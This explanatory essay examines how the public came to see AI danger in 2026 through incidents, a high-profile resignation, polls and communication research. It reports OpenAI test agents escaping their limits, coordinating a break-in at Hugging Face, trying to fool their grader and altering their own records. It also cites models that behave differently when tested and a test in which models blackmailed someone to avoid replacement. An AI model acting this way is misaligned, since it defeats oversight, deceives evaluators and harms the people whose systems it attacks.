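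The biggest difference between pandemics and AI is that people can count a pandemic's cases and deaths. Eight positive samples were enough to establish that Ebola was spreading in Ituri, without anyone having to trust a company's judgement that it could not rule the disease out. Statisticians can even tell when a government hides COVID-19 deaths, because ordinary death records show how many more people died than usual. AI has no agreed definition of a case and, in most countries, no reliable system for reporting incidents.

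Outside laboratories could also study the virus within two weeks of the first reports. That depended partly on luck, since Zhang's team had to defy its government's instructions, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the day after the genome appeared. Releasing the sequence did little to spread a virus that was already infecting people, but releasing a dangerous AI model for every laboratory to test would give the capability to anyone who wanted it. Outside testers therefore need controlled access, which the developer or a government has to grant. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, unlike a virus.

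COVID-19 reached countries at different times. Britons watched Italian hospitals fill up about two weeks before their own did, while most of the deaths in Britain were still preventable. But an AI system that millions of people use online could fail or be misused in many countries on the same day.

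## How did the public learn of AI danger in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was the nearest equivalent in AI to the scenes from Italian hospitals. People could read about it within days, but AI danger drew mass attention only in September, after a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic. Polls had shown long before then that most Americans were worried about AI, so it isn't obvious in what sense the public was late.

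### Who knew about the break-in, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools and work through a task on their own, and it switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. The dates below come mainly from the report OpenAI published on 26 August.

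| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | Agents in training try to get round their limits, start leaving notes for one another, and in some cases get online without permission | One internal team at OpenAI, by about 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
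| 5 July | Agents turn out to have taken control of an internal system, which OpenAI shuts down | OpenAI's responders, though the leaders in charge of incidents do not grasp that the agents are communicating |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Neither company at first |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not whose agents did it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own test was responsible and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
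| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the events of May at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish long reports | The public, now including the number of agents |

OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to discover that its own agents were behind it, and it told the public a day later. On 17 July, before it knew this, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts this delay among the main findings because the next target could be a bank or a hospital. No disclosure rule would have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

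OpenAI's staff saw agents getting online without permission around 26 May, but the public did not hear about it until ten weeks later. After the takeover of the internal system in July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the affected software. It then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders might have asked harder questions about restarting the tests if they had known what had happened.

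### From one or two agents to about 700

Before the August reports, people outside OpenAI generally thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

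Part of the jump may come from counting different things. OpenAI attributes the break-in to two models, which a reader could easily mistake for two agents, but a company can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. The number of agents matters for judging the danger. A single misbehaving agent looks like a fault, but 700 agents that divide the work can do things that none of them could do alone, and METR found that they had done so.

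METR's findings also changed the apparent motive. Many news reports had described the break-in as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic marker worked so they could fool it. Some also tried to alter the records of what they had done, and succeeded in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, always on a small scale. This makes the incident more worrying than plain cheating and affects how far investigators can rely on the records.

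By the end of August this was one of the more legible danger signals AI had produced. Hugging Face, which had no reason to protect OpenAI, had published its own technical analysis on 29 July. The two companies had independently found the same stolen passwords and keys, so their accounts supported each other. METR had read about 1,300 records of individual agents, though within limits OpenAI had set.

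The evidence still had gaps. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The two August reports were also long, at 128 pages combined, and few people would read them.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar escapes by their own models about a week apart, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

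### The resignation of 8 September

Thirteen days after the August reports, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers used milder language with the press.

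The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 14 September the opening post had 170 million views on X, though one person can account for several views. In a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculated that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Leike had co-led a safety team there and left in 2024 with similar complaints.

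Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) shortened this to Anthropic having "no plan yet", which leaves out that Hubinger was talking about systems that do not exist yet.

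Coxon described what his colleagues believed and Hubinger gave a personal estimate, but neither statement contained a measurement. Hubinger stated his view under his own name while working for the company, so anyone can verify that he holds it, but there is no way to verify that the chance is above 10%. The September statements therefore made the beliefs of some insiders legible to the public, rather than the danger itself.

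That was still useful to know, because sceptics had long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. His resignation and Hubinger's reply make the sceptics' suspicion harder to believe, but they don't rule it out for the companies, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, objected that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and that the press was ignoring a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer function. The first objection is weakened by Coxon's earlier work at OpenAI, though he could not have learned the probability of extinction even from a long career in the industry. The second is partly compatible with Coxon's warning, because a country without working regulators is badly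 placed to deal with any AI danger.

### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had already given much the same warning. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023; Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024; and several less famous cases, including Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026. Hubinger's estimate was not unusual either. In a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording, though the questions did not include Hubinger's ten-year limit.

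Noah Smith, an economics writer, says he doesn't know why Coxon's warning spread so much further. He suggests the reason may have been AI's recent solution to a famous mathematical problem, the attack on Hugging Face, or a general sense that AI had become much more capable.

The mathematics result has the best timing, since OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on the day Coxon resigned. The result also made his talk of "superhuman" systems easier to believe. But most people would have had only a few hours to hear about it before his posts spread widely, so it probably did more to keep the story going than to start it.

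People had known about the attack on Hugging Face for seven weeks, and about its full scale for nearly two weeks, without a comparable reaction. The attack may still have made them readier to react later. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development that month, he cited the attack as one reason he had become more worried.

A general sense that AI was improving could explain why 2026 differed from 2023, but not why September differed from the spring, when most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) combines the three explanations, arguing that people had tried for years to raise alarm about AI with little effect, until the summer's events made the public more receptive. He adds that fear is the simplest story to tell. This is plausible, but fear was just as simple a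 story in 2023, so the summer's events must account for most of the change.

Agreement from people who stayed at the company may also have mattered. A company can dismiss a departing critic as disappointed or badly informed, but not easily when its head of alignment science says the critic is right. Amodei then said, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". His agreement came too late to explain the first night, but Hubinger's reply, which also received 42 million views, came early enough.

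Chance may also explain a good deal of why some warnings spread and others don't. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik and colleagues had more than 14,000 people choose songs by unknown bands on separate copies of a website. When visitors could see what others had downloaded, different songs became hits on different copies. The best songs rarely failed completely, but nobody could have predicted the hits from the songs alone. If warnings spread the same way, nobody can count on one resignation reaching the public in time.

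### What the polls asked

At least four polls within a year asked Americans about the end of humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, and YouGov later published its own survey. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University's poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation.

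| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | March 2026, adults | How concerned people are that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
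| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The questions are too different for the top and bottom rows to show that alarm rose by 20 points in a year. A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can sensibly be very concerned and still call it unlikely. The 73% therefore measures how many people take the possibility seriously, and the 27% is a better guide to how many expect it to happen. The same YouGov poll for Yahoo found that 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control, so some people evidently expect humans to lose control of AI without being killed by it.

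Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data, using only surveys that had recruited people at random. He left out surveys of panels that anyone can join, such as YouGov's, because they can produce badly wrong answers. As an example, he cites a poll of such a panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

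All five surveys in Max Roser's comparison found more negative than positive views of AI. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In the Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post in October, 17% thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it was "extremely good". These questions were about AI in general, so the answers confirm the negative mood but not the fear of extinction.

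In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

AI companies held most of the evidence about AI danger, but most of the public did not trust their leaders. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. The distrust predated the summer's incidents. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, 78% thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves.

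### Was the public late?

Polls from before the summer are evidence against the claim that the public was late to recognize AI danger. In May 2023, an Ipsos poll for Reuters found that 61% of 4,415 American adults thought AI posed a risk to humanity's future. Shevlane's article on extreme risks, whose publication is one possible warning date for AI hacking, appeared the same month. By that measure, the recognition lag for AI danger in general was close to zero.

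The events of the summer and early autumn of 2026 changed public opinion little. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). From 24 to 28 September, after the break-in and the resignation, 64% of 2,140 adults gave much the same answer to the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May had found a higher figure, 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53% in September.

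Some polls found a rise in worry about AI. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a survey of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. But each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is √(3² + 3²), or roughly 4 points, so the rise could be noise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reached a stronger conclusion. Worry about AI, already common, may have grown a little.

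Far more voters had believed AI was dangerous than had paid it much attention. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably cause human extinction left it out of their top two, and this group made up a quarter of all voters. By late September, 69% of respondents in the Reuters poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. The two figures are not directly comparable, because following the news is easier than changing a vote, but they are consistent with a public that had begun to pay attention to a danger it already believed in.

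Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which may be unfair. A voter gains little by ranking an issue first if no candidate offers a choice on it, and in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. SmarterArticles finds a similar puzzle in people who fear AI and use it anyway. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person giving up a chatbot would not make the world noticeably safer, so using one is consistent with fearing AI. It is also possible that many people agree with an alarming statement when a pollster reads it out and then rarely think about it again.

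Most Americans were worried about AI long before outsiders could examine the Hugging Face incident and check the evidence of AI hacking. Shoppers similarly gave up CFC spray cans before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. No incident or test has yet shown how likely AI is to kill everyone, and it is hard to see how one could.

People can change a belief without new evidence if they had little evidence for it to begin with. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 while the models were becoming far more capable, so it can hardly have been tracking the danger. The public started worrying about AI early but paid attention late, and it still lacked evidence for its worst fears.

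### What the political response showed

Politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation within days. According to Smith, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. Governor J. B. Pritzker of Illinois called for federal safety rules. Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, and the heads of several rival companies quickly agreed. President Trump resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

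This showed that a warning can spread from a social network to national politics in less than a week if it catches on. Politicians did not necessarily have new evidence, since the Hugging Face reports had been public for two weeks and the belief that AI might kill everyone had been common among researchers for years. Most of what followed consisted of speeches, essays and draft bills, none of which could bind a company.

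The response also did not show that Americans would accept a harsh emergency measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But when people could choose between several policies, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, had found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Events since then should have raised support for stopping, so the 30% figure is probably lower in large part because people could choose a milder option.

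These questions were also about restraining companies, not about whether people would give up a service they use, let alone accept the closure of computing centres. Support for a general slowdown is a weak guide to how people would answer if the measure affected them.

The polls do show some support for regulation in general. Even in February and March, 65% of the 1,330 adults in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the September Reuters poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the opposite, a result at odds with the president's argument about China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI. It also reported that protecting workers mattered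 to roughly eight in ten people, about as many as keeping AI under human control did, so politicians could respond to public worry about AI without addressing catastrophic risks.

Democrats and Republicans had also begun to differ on AI. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks "very serious". Unlike on climate change, the parties still agreed about the aim, since similar shares of both told the Associated Press and NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

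## What makes non-experts take an AI warning seriously?

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, though few had seen evidence of the danger that they could judge for themselves. People can form such a belief by listening to experts, hearing about an accident, or watching or trying an AI system. Researchers have tested written and spoken warnings on thousands of people, but they have tested demonstrations much less. They can't stage real accidents for an experiment, so the evidence on accidents comes mostly from history.

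### What people respond to in a warning

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which short messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they had 1,063 American adults compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Forced choices avoid a problem with rating scales, on which people tend to rate everything highly.

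Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and second to last in some other groups, although the abstract says it came last in every demographic group. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their minds, so even the last-place message could have an effect. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Eleven months later, Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction spread very widely, so the average person's preferences are a poor guide to which warning will spread.

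Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They advise campaigners to talk about everyday worries, because this would create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This may be good campaigning, but it is a poor basis for consent to an emergency measure, because a voter who supports AI regulation to protect jobs has not agreed to closing computing centres because of a hacking danger.

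Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

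The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, indistinguishable from no effect. People also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe. The headlines may still distract people slightly from present harms, but the experiments give little reason to expect a large effect.

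Stories about an individual victim raise concern about AI risks more than stories that give figures, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Tabi Ward and colleagues measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after they read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and the most compelling was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. A commenter objected that raising concern is a good aim only if people also come to understand something true.

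People who are new to the subject seem the easiest to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then took 35 minutes of questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. Assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

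| How much they already knew | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of its two authors was the speaker. It also shows why a change of opinion is weak evidence that people are better informed. The Harvard audience's answers started far above 5%, the median AI researchers gave to nearly the same question in Katja Grace's survey, and then moved further away. The researchers may be wrong, but the size of the shift doesn't show whether they are.

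### Trying AI and watching it work

There seems to be no good published trial that measures people's opinions before and after a demonstration of a dangerous AI capability. The closest experiments expose people to AI in ordinary work.

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They asked about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. Afterwards the ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were no more worried about losing their own jobs. The participants weren't surveyed beforehand, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

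This result is not surprising, because people who use a chatbot to tidy up an email see what AI is good for, but not what an agent could do to a bank's computers. Telling sceptics to "just try it" may therefore reassure them about dangers they have not seen.

An American experiment also found that personal experience with an algorithm had little effect on people's views about wider policy. In 2023, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired about 1,500 online workers, telling some that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. Workers assigned by the algorithm were no more or less willing than the others to let governments use algorithms, even if it had turned them down for the better-paid task. Reading experts' comments about AI did change people's views, sometimes against their initial leanings. For example, workers who read mostly negative comments were 8 points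 less likely to support using AI to decide where to step up action against illegal building. In King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, Margalit describes this openness as a perhaps temporary opportunity to build a coalition across party lines.

A story can partly substitute for an experience that nobody has had. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments from the University of Michigan in which participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Co-writing a story made the risks feel closer than reading a ready-made one did, by 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy views was 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 for science funding. With the larger effect, a random co-writer would have a stronger view than a random reader about 65% of the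 time. The experiments did not cover AI danger, and the same technique could presumably make an imaginary risk feel close too.

A proper trial of demonstrations would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch an AI agent break into a practice computer, read a description of the same event, or watch an agent do something harmless. They would survey everyone before, just afterwards and a month later. Another group should watch a rigged demonstration of something the model cannot do. If that group became as worried as the people who watched the real break-in, it would suggest that demonstrations are persuasive but do not help people tell a real danger from a false one.

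### The dispute over warning shots

Some people who worry about AI expect a visible accident to persuade the public where arguments have not. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay prompted partly by the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, describes the next scare as a welcome chance to change the public debate. Search data give this view some support. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, there were almost no searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. A 2023 statement signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, which ranked AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war, had produced no such rise in searches.

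Others reply that whether an event counts as a "warning shot" depends on how people interpret it. After a near miss, people who already fear the danger think about how close it came to disaster, while others see only a fault that engineers have since fixed. Similarly, some people take Cold War near misses as evidence of luck, and others take them as evidence that the safeguards worked. Someone who promises to take AI seriously after a warning shot may therefore only be promising to change their mind if they see something they find convincing.

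People disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI itself called it a warning shot, and *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. But industry critics blamed such incidents on lax security at the companies, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that alarmed commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. Even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026).

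Two American nuclear accidents suggest that people's reactions to a danger depend heavily on what they already believe about it. In October 1966 part of the fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit, and the public hardly reacted. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Well over 100,000 people left the area, and regulators stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. By then the country had an anti-nuclear movement, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the 1979 accident was much more serious and released some radioactive gas.

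Supporters of a halt to superintelligence research have proposed eight conditions that an AI accident must meet to change policy. The Hugging Face break-in met only some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Such an event can plausibly happen | Met |
| Timing | There is still time to prevent something worse | Unknown |
| Impact | People feel it strongly | Weak, since it hardly disrupted ordinary life |
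| Suddenness | There is one shocking moment | Weak, since the facts came out over six weeks |
| Surprise | It contradicts what people expected | Strong for the public, weaker for specialists |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Mixed, since critics blamed poor security |
| Backlash | People want to restrain AI rather than build more of it | Mixed |
| Available response | Somebody has a worked-out policy ready | Weak, since new proposals were still appearing in September |

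Backlash may be the hardest condition to meet. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that dozens of companies led by the chip maker Nvidia responded to the July incident by forming an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefence. A pandemic caused with AI's help could have a similar effect, because people would want AI to help design the vaccine. Investigators might also never establish that AI was involved.

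Public attention to an attack depends less on its technical sophistication than on whether it disrupts daily life. In 2021 criminals locked up the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without reaching the pipeline's controls, and the resulting shutdown caused petrol queues across the Southeast. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but drew little lasting attention abroad. The public may therefore barely notice the incidents from which specialists learn the most about AI.

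*Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more radically that the most dangerous systems would give no warning, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and companies could respond that the remedy was a smarter one. The page points out that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. It also notes that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them, because some officials already wanted to.

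This argument depends on how abruptly AI becomes able to defeat human control. If many generations of models fall slightly short, some should fail visibly, as OpenAI's agents did. If the change comes within one generation, the first serious attempt could succeed, with no earlier failure to serve as a warning. Nobody knows which is more likely, so waiting for a clear accident is risky even for people who think one will probably come. According to the web page, an accident could still help if governments had prepared for it.

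### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

People also judge a warning by what the speaker stands to gain. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Calling a technology the most consequential in history warns the public but also attracts investors. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The timing of a single funding round is weak evidence of motive, though, because a company that raises money often will publish most things shortly before a round.

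Some people also suspect that big companies want strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. This motive is economically plausible, since a $10 million safety audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion and 50% at a company with sales of $20 million. Rules that exempt small developers largely remove this advantage, so a company's position on exemptions is some evidence of its motives.

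The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* asks why a company about to sell shares to the public would say on television that its product could wipe out humanity. The warning might attract investors who want a stake in something powerful, but it might also frighten off customers and invite regulation, so it is hard to infer a motive from the warning alone.

Insiders who leave can give better evidence that they are sincere, especially if speaking out costs them money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the shares, but he could not have counted on that. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect Google. Their behaviour is hard to explain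 as marketing for their former employers, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Laypeople can examine a forecasting record more directly. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he used to side with the sceptics, and argues that people who warned about AI have been right for ten years while their critics kept getting it wrong. Comparing records is a sensible way to choose between experts if someone counts all the forecasts on both sides, not only the memorable ones. But most forecasts that have come due were about AI's capabilities, and forecasters who got those right could still be wrong about whether AI will escape human control.

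Companies that admit a danger may make people more anxious. Gardels (2026) argued this in mid-September, just after Amodei had called for slower development, in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. He welcomed a limited pause but questioned whether companies could develop and enforce adequate safeguards. His claim about anxiety is plausible, since an admission from a company that could have denied the danger is worth taking seriously. But the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in late September as in February, so any effect on that opinion was small. If the danger is real, more anxiety may be a reasonable response to better information.

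### What an honest demonstration must disclose

Evidence can persuade people without making a danger legible. In November 1992 the NBC programme *Dateline* showed a General Motors pickup truck catching fire in a crash test. Viewers did not know that the testers had attached small rocket motors to the truck to make sure the fuel ignited. GM found out, and NBC apologised on air the following February. Days before the apology, a jury had held GM responsible for a teenager's death in a similar truck, although an appeal court later threw out the verdict. The danger may have been real, but the trick gave GM a good reason to attack the whole report.

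AI demonstrations can mislead in similar ways. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to chat with someone about drawings and hand gestures in real time. Google had actually given the model still images and typed prompts, and had shortened the delays. Earlier that year, many news reports said GPT-4 had hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and had lied about being a robot. The model did write the lie, but a researcher had suggested the site and operated the browser for it.

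How researchers set up a test can also change how serious a danger looks. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a version of the test where Claude stated whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. A headline with only the 96% figure would be accurate, but readers would learn little from it about the risk in an ordinary office.

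An honest demonstration should therefore disclose:

- which model it used, which safeguards were off, and whether outsiders can use the same version;
- the full instructions and setting, including any options the designers took away from the model;
- everything people did to help, and anything they simulated or edited;
- how many attempts they made and how many failed;
- how well an older model, or a person with ordinary tools, does at the same task;
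- who paid for the demonstration and what they could gain from it;
- what it leaves open, such as how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

To tell whether a film shows something a model does reliably or a rare success, viewers need to know how many attempts the model made. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds only 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a film could show just that success. The danger can still be real, since a criminal can also try 100 times.

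If some details are too dangerous to publish, the organisers should say what they are withholding and show it to a third-party evaluator. They can also let a sceptic choose the practice computer on the day, which makes cheating much harder.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave a good example of a legible demonstration in February 1986, during the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He clamped a piece of rubber from one of the rocket's seals, put it in iced water and showed that it sprang back slowly when he released it. Viewers could see what he was doing, and anyone with the same rubber, a clamp and iced water could check the result, although it did not prove what had destroyed the shuttle.

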